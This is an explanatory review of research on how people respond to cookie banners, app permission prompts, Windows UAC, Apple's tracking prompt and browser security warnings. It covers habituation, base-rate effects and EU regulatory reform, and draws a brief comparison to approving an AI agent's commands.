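A banner's design can change people's answers without making those answers wrong, because some people may not mind either way. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, therefore asked participants about their choices afterwards. The participants were 150 students, mainly first-year computer scientists, in lecture halls in Innsbruck and Münster, who thought they were evaluating a flight search site.

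The site first asked for consent to three uses of cookies, with all the boxes empty. One group saw a plain button that confirmed their selection. Another group also saw a bright yellow button labelled "Select all and confirm", which accepted all three regardless of what the person had ticked. Refusing took one click in both versions. The yellow button made accepting everything easier and was easy to mistake for the ordinary way to continue. The researchers later told the students what they had agreed to and measured their regret on a scale from 1 to 5.

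| | Plain button only (52 students) | With yellow "select all" button (50 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to all three uses | 23.1% | 54.0% |
| Agreed to none | 50.0% | 32.0% |
| Remembered their choice correctly | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Regret before being told | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| Regret after being told | 2.39 | 2.69 |

Regret rose significantly only in the group with the yellow button. Of the 27 students who clicked it, only 55.6% remembered correctly what they had agreed to, and their regret averaged 3.20. Some of their consent was therefore a mistake. But even after the students learned the truth, average regret for the group as a whole stayed below the middle of the scale, so many of them seem to have had no strong objection. They also had little to lose, because they were using a mock site in a lecture hall.

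A third group saw the yellow button with only one use of cookies to decide on. Across both groups with the yellow button, about a third of the students who clicked it had first ticked at least one box, so some had evidently started to make their own choice before the button overrode it.

The 40 participants in the study by Nouwens and colleagues also looked back at their answers. The paper concludes that most answers did not match people's ideal settings, but its mismatches include people who "somewhat" agreed that their answers matched. Of the 30 people whose responses it breaks down, 16 agreed at least somewhat, 11 disagreed and 3 were neutral. Those who always accepted said that they did not care much about privacy or wanted the window to go away. One person refused every time, however many clicks it took, and eight based their decisions on how much they trusted the site or the companies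 and how sensitive the data was.

Many people seem to take the site into account. With the neutral design, 53.5% of Farronato and colleagues' participants gave different answers on different sites, and they were more willing to share data with sites that they knew or that were popular. The rest always gave the same answer, usually "accept all", which could be a habit or a settled decision. Closing the pop-up is even harder to interpret, because 60% of participants believed that clicking the "x" rejected all cookies, when it left the settings unchanged.

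### Cutting the number of requests

Regulators have acted against individual banner layouts. Google, for example, was fined 150 million euros because its refuse option appeared only after a further click, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023). Reducing the number of requests has been much harder. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced "Do Not Track", a setting that let users tell websites not to track them, but the advertising industry ignored it.

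Germany has since created a legal framework for consent managers, programs that store people's choices and pass them on to websites. But the government let websites ignore the programs' signals, and by June 2026 the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one, as the German news site Netzpolitik reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader reform as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Maruccia's *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created*, people could accept or refuse with a single click, and sites would have to respect the answer for at least six months. Later, people could set their preferences in the browser, which websites would have to follow. News media would be exempt from the browser rule because they depend on advertising.

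A waiting period between requests helps people who want to refuse because it gives them fewer chances to accept by mistake. Suppose a person makes this mistake one time in ten, and a site stops asking once they accept. If the site asks every month, the chance that it gets consent within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If it has to wait six months between requests, it can ask only twice, and the chance falls to 19%.

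Asking people less often might not make them answer more carefully. During the week of ordinary browsing, Farronato and colleagues showed one group a pop-up up to once every 10 minutes and another up to once an hour. The first group saw 76% more pop-ups but made the same choices. In both groups, people became more likely over time to close the pop-up without choosing. Europeans have been clicking on banners for years, though, and a one-week experiment can't rule out that attention declines over a longer period.

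The member states have since weakened the proposal. The browser setting has been "removed entirely" from the negotiating position that the Council of the EU agreed on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Council would keep the current cookie rules but let sites use more kinds of cookies without asking, for example to measure audiences or keep a device secure. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose, Kosmo reports. In the example above, asking every four months gives a 27% chance of a mistaken "accept" within a year. Germany, which voted against the Council's position, thought three months was long enough, according to Netzpolitik's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

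Kollnig (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* that governments feared a browser setting would cost news publishers advertising revenue. Kollnig, a researcher who supports the Commission's idea, replies that California has had a similar signal since 2020 and online advertising has not collapsed. That signal, the Global Privacy Control, covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it restricts websites less than a general refusal of tracking would. Twelve US states now require websites to honour it.

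The European Parliament has not agreed on its position, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after it does. Its members have submitted 1,840 amendments, and the lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*. The existing rules remain in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

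## How do people answer requests from apps and operating systems?

Cookie banners usually ask for something that does little for the visitor, but people often have a reason to agree to a phone app's request, since a map needs the phone's location and a video call needs the microphone. Android, Google's phone operating system, used to list an app's permissions before people installed it. Since version 6.0, it has used runtime prompts, which appear when an app first requests a particular kind of access.

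### Permission lists at installation

Under the old system, the last page before installation showed what the app could do, such as read contacts or send text messages. Android 2.2 had 134 such permissions. People could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people noticed, understood and acted on the permissions list. Of 308 Android users surveyed online, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Because people may exaggerate their caution, the researchers also watched participants install a coupon app on their own phones in a laboratory, without mentioning security. Of 24 people, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the list was there, and ten did not know it existed. About 90% of apps showed a list, and three of the ten who knew about it said, unprompted,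 that they used to read it but had stopped.

Few people understood Android's list of app permissions well. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Some mistakes came from Android's wording. It listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who thought it let an app place calls.

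The laboratory participants also had to say whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Most of the apps could not, but to work this out people had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts and see that it was missing from the list.

Even so, the permission list stopped some installations. In the survey, 56.7% said they had decided against an app at least once because of its permissions. Only five of the 25 laboratory participants (20%) could give details of such a decision, and this figure is probably more reliable. Two of those five had understood the permissions very poorly, so they may have refused harmless apps. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had cancelled an installation because of them.

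Felt and colleagues suggested that a small group of attentive users might protect everyone else by writing reviews. This resembles the informed minority argument about contract terms, but it is more likely to work for app permissions. Five of the 25 participants sometimes paid attention to permissions and understood them, whereas only one or two in a thousand software shoppers opened a licence. Six participants had learned about an app's permissions from reviews or news reports.

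Android's designers chose to ask for permissions at installation because they feared that people who saw too many prompts would start to approve them all. Felt and colleagues found that people dismissed the installation list in much the same way. The list also appeared before people had used the app, so they could not see which feature needed which permission.

### What apps did once they had permission

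In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people phones that recorded every time an app used a protected resource. The participants used them as their main phones for a week. Apps made about 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75.1% of requests, the person had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

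Many of these requests were trivial, such as checking for a network connection. The phones took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 more sensitive permissions, such as those for location and text messages. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants the screenshots, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 participants said they would have blocked at least one request. Overall, participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%).

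Android could not have asked about each use, because apps obtained sensitive data through these permissions 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds. The iPhone already asked only the first time an app wanted a kind of data, and Android 6.0 later did the same. The weakness of this approach is that the first answer applies to later uses too. Someone who lets a weather app read their location while they check the forecast has also allowed it to do so later, when the app is not on the screen.

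Wijesekera and colleagues wanted phones to ask for permission only when a request was likely to surprise the user. Their 2017 paper, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, proposed a model that infers when circumstances have changed enough to ask again. Android took the simpler approach of offering narrower choices. Android 10 let people allow location access only while using the app, and Android 11 added a one-time permission for location, the microphone and the camera.

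### How often people refuse a runtime prompt

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. An app on their own phones recorded their answers to permission requests and often asked for their reasons immediately afterwards. Participants allowed 84% of requests, and about half of them refused at least one.

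*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, for 30 days each. Participants refused 16.7% of 36,152 requests. The average refusal rate was 12.0% in the United States and 25.0% in Argentina. Both studies required participants to install an app that monitored their phone, which probably put off some of the most privacy-conscious people.

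People therefore refused requests at about half the rate at which Wijesekera and colleagues' participants said they would have blocked them. Part of the gap may arise because a real refusal, unlike a hypothetical one, can stop a feature from working. The two figures also cover different requests, because only an app in use can show a runtime prompt, while the 35% includes requests from apps running out of sight. Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from visible apps, which is the fairer comparison.

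People often chose a narrower permission when they could. About 11% of Cao and colleagues' participants had Android 10, and two thirds of the location permissions those users granted applied only while they were using the app. Participants said they would have preferred to grant only temporary access for 24% of the permissions they allowed. A plain "allow" button would have recorded these answers as full approval.

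### What the refusals depend on

Bonné and colleagues let participants choose several reasons for each answer. The most common reasons for allowing a request were wanting to use a feature that needed the permission (68.2% of approvals) and trusting the developer (32.1%). The most common reasons for refusing were that the app shouldn't need the permission (40.8% of refusals), that the app would probably work without it, and that the participant could always allow it later (40.4% each). Participants gave wanting the screen to go away as a reason for only 10.2% of approvals and 13.2% of refusals.

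These reasons suggest that many people gave the requests some thought. But they are self-reports, and a person who tapped "allow" out of habit can easily think of a sensible reason a moment later. A more informative test is whether refusal rates change with features of the request that ought to matter.

| Request | Share refused | Study |
|---|---|---|
| App visible to the user | 29% (hypothetical) | Wijesekera and colleagues |
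| App running out of sight | 43% (hypothetical) | Wijesekera and colleagues |
| Expected when the prompt appeared | 12.2% | Cao and colleagues |
| Not expected when the prompt appeared | 26.9% | Cao and colleagues |
| Expected at installation | 10.2% | Cao and colleagues |
| Not expected at installation | 14.2% | Cao and colleagues |
| App explained the request | 7.1% | Cao and colleagues |
| App did not explain the request | 15.4% | Cao and colleagues |

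The clearest pattern is that people are more likely to refuse requests that don't fit what they are doing. Cao and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were about 3.4 times as high for an unexpected request as for an expected one. Their regression model accounted for other factors, including the country, the type of permission, and differences between individual people and apps.

However, people answered each request before the researchers asked whether they had expected it, and someone who has just refused may be more inclined to call the request unexpected. The question at installation avoids this problem because it came before any prompt appeared, and the gap there was much smaller (10.2% against 14.2%). People also had less information at installation, so the true effect of surprise probably lies between the two gaps.

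It is unclear whether explanations make people more willing to agree, because the 7.1% refusal rate for explained requests leaves out some refusals. Some apps show their own message before the system prompt to say why they want the permission. If the person taps "Not now", the app may never show the system prompt, and the refusal isn't counted. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals among the English messages alone, but left them out because few apps behaved this way. They recorded only 1,804 explanations that led to a system prompt, and 7.1% of those is about 128 refusals. Adding the 540 would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. The two counts may not be fully comparable, since one person can put off the same request several times.

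A stated purpose may also be false. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations gave incorrect purposes. An explanation that leads people to approve a request may therefore not help them tell good requests from bad ones.

Trust in the developer isn't always enough for people to approve a request. Participants in the study by Bonné and colleagues refused 57 requests because they considered the permission very sensitive, and in 35 of those cases they did not say that they distrusted the developer. Trust also affects which apps people install. The company behind an app was the second most common factor in choosing it, after price. Someone who installs apps only from companies they trust can reasonably approve most of those apps' requests.

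Some people who approve most permission requests may do so because they chose their apps well. Cao and colleagues found some evidence of this. Of the 1,027 participants who made more than ten decisions, 296 scored high on a privacy questionnaire but refused fewer requests than average. Participants with high scores were also somewhat better at predicting which permissions an app would request.

Other approvals were reluctant. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, participants who had just allowed a request said in 10% of cases that they minded giving the access. At the end of the study, the researchers asked how comfortable they would be with a particular app having access that it already had. In 29% of cases, they answered "not at all comfortable". These later questions explained what the permission meant, for example that an app with access to storage could see the person's photos. Some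 people had probably not understood what they were allowing, even though they had a reason for allowing it.

### User Account Control in Windows

Phone permissions mostly concern data. The closest older case to approving an AI agent's command is User Account Control (UAC), introduced with Windows Vista. When a program needs an administrator's powers, for example to install software, Windows stops it and asks the person to confirm. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control Technical Reference*, an administrator only has to click "Yes" or "No", while anyone else has to enter an administrator's credentials. As with an agent's command, the request interrupts a task the person has usually started, and one click lets a program change the whole computer. The prompt identifies the program but doesn't show everything it will do, much like a request to run `python3 setup.py`.

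Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) observed and interviewed 45 people about their use of Windows User Account Control (UAC) and found that 69% did not apply it correctly. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% did not know the benefits of an account with fewer powers or the risks of one with more. In an earlier report, Motiee and colleagues wrote that most participants did not understand the prompts or consider them carefully. The 69% is a share of people, so it does not show what share of unsafe requests they caught. Still, these participants seem to have given the prompts far less thought than Android users gave to requests for their location or microphone, likely in part because the requests were harder to judge. Most people have some idea why a map needs their location, but few know whether an installer needs full control of the system.

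In Windows Vista's early months, people saw at least one User Account Control prompt in half of their sessions, according to OSnews' *Rethinking User Account Control*. A session here lasts from log-on to log-off or 24 hours, whichever is shorter. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Promises To Improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008) reports that Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts.

Microsoft also intended Vista's permission prompts to put pressure on software companies, whose customers would see a warning whenever a program requested more power than it needed. This seems to have worked, as the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 when Vista came out to 168,149 in August 2008, a drop of 78%. An approval prompt can therefore make a system safer even if people always click "Yes", provided that it pressures developers into asking for less.

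For Windows 7, Microsoft cut the prompts further. Computerworld reports that one reason was a study of users' "click fatigue", and that Microsoft expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista, based on testing before the release. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows would by default still ask when a program tried to change the computer, but no longer when people changed Windows settings themselves. Users who weren't administrators could also install updates from Windows Update without a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*. These changes removed many requests that people had just triggered themselves and would almost always approve.

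### Apple's tracking prompt

Most people approve phone permissions, but a large share refuse when an app asks to track them. Since iOS 14.5, released in April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt offers "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and either choice takes one tap. Apple also forbids apps to withhold features from people who refuse.

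Estimates of the share of people who allow tracking vary widely. In May 2021 the analytics company Flurry put it at about 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app makers, reported about 40% that spring.

The figures differ partly because they count different people. AppsFlyer's figure covers people who saw the prompt in apps that chose to show it. An iPhone user can turn off all tracking requests in the settings, and each app then records a refusal without showing the prompt. If 50 of an app's 100 users have done this, and 20 of the other 50 tap "Allow", the opt-in rate is 40% among those who saw the prompt but 20% among all users. The figures also depend on the mix of apps and countries, and early ones described people who had updated their phones within days or weeks of the release.

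Even 40% is far below the 84% of requests that participants in Bonné and colleagues' study allowed. The reasons people gave on Android help explain the gap, since features that people want rarely depend on advertising tracking, and the app works just as well without it. The tracking prompt's wording is also unusually blunt about what the company will do.

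## Why do people stop noticing a repeated warning?

Three of the Android users Felt and colleagues observed said they had stopped reading permission lists. The usual explanation is habituation, which for years researchers mostly assumed without measuring. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, review eleven earlier experiments and count seven that only inferred habituation from people's behaviour. In one of the seven, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They may be right, but people can ignore a warning for other reasons and are not always aware of why they do.

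### What habituation is

Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. It saves an animal from spending energy on things that have never mattered. According to one widely used theory, the brain builds a model of a stimulus on first exposure and compares later stimuli with that model. The response weakens when they match and returns when something looks different.

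A habituated response recovers at least partly after a break from the stimulus. Habituation can also spread to similar-looking stimuli, which researchers call generalisation.

Habituation reduces how much of a repeated warning a person takes in. People often confuse it with habit, which is a learned response to a cue, such as pressing "accept" when a banner appears. Because habituation happens without awareness, researchers can learn little about it from interviews and have turned to physical measurements.

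Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of neural activity. When people see the same picture again, the response in the regions that process it usually shrinks. Neuroscientists still debate whether this happens because the neurons tire or because the brain has learned to expect the picture. Eye trackers, which are cheaper, count fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. People make fewer fixations on pictures they have seen before, even ones they don't consciously recognise.

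### Five days in a scanner

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used fMRI to study how people habituate to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. EEJournal's *mris show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* describes a "large overall drop" after 13 exposures. Anderson and colleagues also found, in both fMRI and mouse-tracking experiments, that people habituated much less to a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance between showings. A 2016 article, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, reports the same advantage in brain regions related to attention, based on scans of 25 people.

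Those scans covered a single session, so they could not show whether a night's rest undoes the decline. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people, aged 19 to 29, at the same time of day on five consecutive days, and tracked their eyes during the scans. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings, four times each. Twenty always looked the same, and the other 20 appeared in four different forms: with a symbol added, on a red background, with a jiggle, and zooming in. Every image stayed up for three seconds, and participants rated how severe its message was.

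The day's 260 images also included pictures of ordinary software, 20 of them new each day. Fatigue would have weakened participants' response to new pictures as well as repeated ones, so the researchers could separate it from habituation by comparing responses to the two kinds of picture.

In the eye-tracking results, participants made an average of 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Each repeat within a day reduced the number by about a quarter of a fixation, or about 0.76 over the day's three repeats. Overnight, participants regained an average of 0.37, roughly half of the loss. The net loss of about 0.4 a day adds up to 1.6 by the fifth day, close to the observed 1.75.

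The overnight recovery in the scans was significant up to the fourth day but not on the fifth. Recovery may therefore fade over the week, but a direct test of this was significant only in the eye-tracking data.

Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. Within a day, participants made 0.31 fewer eye fixations with each repeat of an unchanged warning and 0.20 fewer with each repeat of a varied one, a decline about a third slower. Over the whole week, the decline per showing was about a fifth slower for varied warnings. Attention to varied warnings did not recover more overnight than attention to unchanged ones.

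The brain data support the same conclusion but don't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. The researchers searched the whole brain for regions where the response declined, then measured the decline in those regions using the same scans, which tends to make an effect look larger than it is.

### Three weeks of app warnings

Participants in the scanner experiment only rated the warnings, so it could not show whether people who looked less closely at warnings also obeyed them less. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which participants had to act on the warnings.

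Researchers built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. The students believed the store had nothing to do with the researchers. Each download brought up a list of permissions, and the instructions forbade four of them, such as deleting the user's photos or charging their credit card. Before starting, the students had to pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they recommended too many risky apps.

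Refusing an app with a forbidden permission was therefore always correct, so the share of such apps that people refused is a detection rate. Of the 134 students who started, 102 stayed long enough to be included in the results. They each saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings included a forbidden permission. One group always saw the same design, while the other saw 16 variations, half of them animated, in sets of four that changed every four days.

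| | Same design (55 people) | Changing design (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky apps refused at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Risky apps refused after three weeks | 55% | 76% |
| Decline | 32 points | 11 points |

Changing the design thus prevented about two thirds of the decline, though people still let through nearly a quarter of the risky apps at the end. For the group with the unchanged design, the researchers' model puts the odds of refusing a risky app as follows, leaving aside the effect of rest:

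log odds of refusal = 2.08 − 0.027 × number of warnings already seen

After 71 warnings, about the average for 15 days, this gives a refusal rate of 54%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. For the changing design, the loss per warning was 0.012, less than half as much. A rest of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a person would refuse the next risky app, but this result is only just significant, and only in a one-sided test.

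The analysis covers only warnings with forbidden permissions, so it doesn't measure how often people refused safe apps. People who saw the changing design may have been better at telling risky apps from safe ones, or they may just have become warier of every app.

### From ordinary notifications to warnings

Most pop-ups have nothing to do with security. One analysis of about 40,000 Android users found they received an average of 26 notifications a day. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, people may tune out a security warning the first time they see it.

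*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of repeated routine messages on 600 people recruited online. Participants had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as a photograph or a cartoon. After each answer, a small box styled like a Firefox message told them how they were doing, and they had to click "continue" to go on. For half of the participants, one of four simulated security messages replaced this box after the first picture. The other half saw the security message after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed 14 routine boxes.

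Converted from the odds in the study's regression model, the shares of people who clicked through were roughly:

| Security message | Seen first | Seen after 14 routine boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location (looks most like the routine box) | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser add-on | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program file | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% |

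The increase for the location request is fairly well supported. The increase for the add-on is significant only in a one-sided test, and its confidence interval is compatible with no effect. The other two messages looked least like the routine box, and people clicked through them no more often after seeing the routine box 14 times. This fits the idea that similarity matters, but so few people clicked through the program-file message that the experiment could hardly have detected a change. Each cell of the table covers only about 60 people.

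To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 routine boxes as at the start, so they had not simply begun to click faster on everything. The researchers acknowledge, however, that participants may have learned where to click on boxes of a familiar shape.

A journal article of the same name, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and another fMRI experiment. It finds that habituation to notifications carries over to warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The carry-over was smaller when warnings looked different from notifications or when people had to respond to them differently. Carry-over may also be why Böhme and Köpsell's users accepted consent dialogs more often when the dialogs resembled licence agreements, though a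 learned habit of accepting would have the same effect.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

Habituation may be why a person approves more and more requests with less and less thought, but at least three other causes can produce the same pattern in a log of clicks.

**Effort and time pressure.** Reading a warning takes attention, and people often have none to spare. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, people pay most attention to security messages that appear between tasks, such as after a video or while a page loads. Someone in the middle of a task may click past a warning the first time they see it. Effort can also build up over time. In the app store experiment, students had to find another app each time they refused, and they may have grown less willing to do that by the third week.

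**Learning from false alarms.** If nothing bad happens after people ignore a warning, they may reasonably conclude that it isn't worth heeding. Researchers call this "crying wolf". It may have contributed to the decline in the app store experiment, since no student suffered harm from installing a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had this experience, yet the group with the changing design kept refusing far more often. That is good evidence that the design mattered, but it doesn't show that habituation explains the whole decline. False alarms could account for the 11 points that the changing-design group lost and for a similar part of the other group's 32.

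This kind of learning can also improve people's decisions. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) looks at North Korean defectors in China, who live under constant risk of surveillance without any warning prompts. Some worried less over time because they had learned which precautions worked. Others relaxed only because nothing had happened yet, and understood the threat no better than before. The second group was in more danger than it realised, since a careless message may do no harm until somebody inspects the phone months later.

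*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) statistically splits a decision aid's effect on repeat users into an immediate effect and a change caused by the repetition. That change can be good, for instance if people learn to follow the aid when it is likely to be right and ignore it when it is likely to be wrong.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they know what to look for. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rayed luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

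Part of this effect can come from sensible guessing. Suppose a reviewer thinks approving an unsafe request is as bad as refusing a safe one. The best policy is then to refuse a request only if it is more likely than not to be unsafe. If half of all requests are unsafe, weak evidence of danger is enough to justify a refusal, but if only 1% are, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely to come from an unsafe request as from a safe one.

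| Share of requests that are unsafe | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row. The detection rate falls only because the reviewer demands stronger evidence before refusing as unsafe requests become rarer. If approving an unsafe request were 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the reviewer would refuse 84% of unsafe requests even if only 1% of requests were unsafe. People may therefore miss rare dangers because they seldom meet them, and how bad they consider each kind of mistake matters as much as their attention.

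### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different response when one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

| Cause | What to change | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The warning's appearance | People notice it again, though its message and reliability are the same |
| Effort or time pressure | The deadline, or the work that a refusal creates | People take more care over every prompt, including unfamiliar ones |
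| Learning from false alarms | Whether ignoring the warning has consequences | People heed the same warning more once ignoring it has caused harm |
| Prevalence | The share of requests that are unsafe | People refuse more unsafe requests but also more safe ones, with about the same d′ |

Rest is a weaker test of habituation, because a night's sleep also relieves tiredness. The new pictures in the scanner experiment and the duck in the online experiment are better tests, because a tired person should respond less to those too. Prevalence is unlikely to explain the decline in the app store experiment, because the random process that determined the share of risky warnings stayed the same for three weeks. But about 37% of the warnings there contained a forbidden permission, a far higher share than people are likely to see in ordinary life.

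No experiment here varied all four factors at once. Such an experiment would need a large sample because the factors probably interact. For instance, a tired person may rely more on what a warning looks like, and someone who rarely meets a real danger has little chance to learn that a warning was true.

### Where the evidence is thin

Vance and colleagues justify their very small sample of fifteen people with a pilot study in which repetition had such a large effect that four participants would have been enough to detect it. That calculation doesn't cover the much smaller difference between varied and unchanged warnings. Most of the brain regions that showed this difference in the scans had p-values between 0.02 and 0.08. The app store experiment is stronger evidence for varied warnings, but its 102 participants were all students at one university, with an average age of 22.

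The stakes were also low. The students risked some course credit, and the people sorting pictures of Batman thought they could lose a few cents for a wrong answer. Still, many of them believed the warnings were real, and one reported a moment of panic. People might pay more attention, and for longer, when their own money or files are at risk. In 2019, Busse and colleagues tried to address this by repeating an earlier experiment on habituation to security warnings with a monetary incentive added. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) classes their study as one that changed the original method, so it is not a straightforward check of the earlier result.

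Three weeks is long for this research, but people use the same operating system or browser for years. Varied warnings may lose their advantage once people have seen every variation, and the students saw a fresh set every four days. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings in chatbots, also calls for longer field trials to find out whether people still pay attention to useful warnings after the novelty wears off.

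Paying less attention to warnings may also do less harm than it seems. Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025) propose in *When Tuning Out Helps* that people who stop reading the warning labels on short videos may still react quickly to the risk itself. So far they have only pilot data. The app store experiment is the strongest evidence here that decisions do get worse, because it measured how many risky apps people let through.

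## When do people heed a browser warning?

The students in the app store experiment refused most risky apps in the first days and far fewer by the third week. Researchers have an older dispute, mainly about web browsers, over whether people heed even a new warning.

Browsers show three main kinds of full-page warning. A malware warning means that a site may infect the computer. A phishing warning means that a site seems to imitate another one to steal passwords or card numbers. SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) encrypts data sent between the browser and a website, and the site proves its identity with a digital certificate. An SSL warning means that the certificate failed the browser's check. Somebody may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire, and the browser usually can't tell which. Some studies report the adherence rate, the share of warnings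 after which people turn back. It is 100% minus the click-through rate.

### Laboratory experiments

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them an SSL warning along the way. On their bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 clicked through the warning, as did 55% with Firefox 3 and 90% with Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, the figures were 95%, 60% and 100%. In the same team's survey of 409 people, fewer than half had said they would go on to the site. Lorrie Faith Cranor, one of the researchers, told SC Magazine that people "don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them."

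An earlier experiment on phishing had more mixed results. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, told 60 people that they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips on Amazon and a cheap gadget on eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a fake email about the order with a link to a fake login page. All but two people followed at least one link. What happened next depended on the browser's warning:

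| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, interrupts and asks for a choice | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, interrupts and asks for a choice | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, small box with no choice | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

Of the 39 people who saw one of the two interrupting warnings, 30 (77%, though the paper reports 79%) gave away no information. The small warning box worked no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and people who were already typing dismissed it without noticing.

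People also take more risks in a laboratory than at home. In a 2007 study of Internet Explorer's SSL warning, 53% of 57 participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own passwords instead of playing a role did. In a replication of an experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

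### Millions of real warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided this problem by using telemetry, the usage data that browsers send to their makers. It covered 25.4 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, and *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports how often users heeded it before and after the change.

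| Warning | Browser | Date | Click-through rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 2013 | 7.2% | Akhawe and Felt |
| Malware | Chrome | 2013 | 23.2% | Akhawe and Felt |
| Phishing | Firefox | 2013 | 9.1% | Akhawe and Felt |
| Phishing | Chrome | 2013 | 18.0% | Akhawe and Felt |
| SSL | Firefox (test version) | 2013 | 33.0% | Akhawe and Felt |
| SSL | Chrome | 2013 | 70.2% | Akhawe and Felt |
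| SSL | Chrome, last month of the old design | 2014 | 63% | Felt and colleagues |
| SSL | Chrome, first weeks of the new design | 2014 | 38% | Felt and colleagues |
| SSL | Chrome, four months later | December 2014 to January 2015 | 39% | Felt and colleagues |

The newest of these rates is more than a decade old. Firefox has since changed its warnings too. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) reports that a redesign met its goals, which included helping people understand the situation and keeping them off unsafe sites.

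Download warnings show the largest gap between laboratory and field. In the earlier experiment, where 81% of participants ignored a download warning, all 120 participants noticed it, according to CybSafe's *Don't work. Can't work?*. In real use, a Microsoft employee reported a click-through rate below 5% for Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads, and Felt's undated slides, *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings*, give the same figure for Chrome. The comparison is not quite fair, because the laboratory warning was about an ordinary PDF that participants needed for their task.

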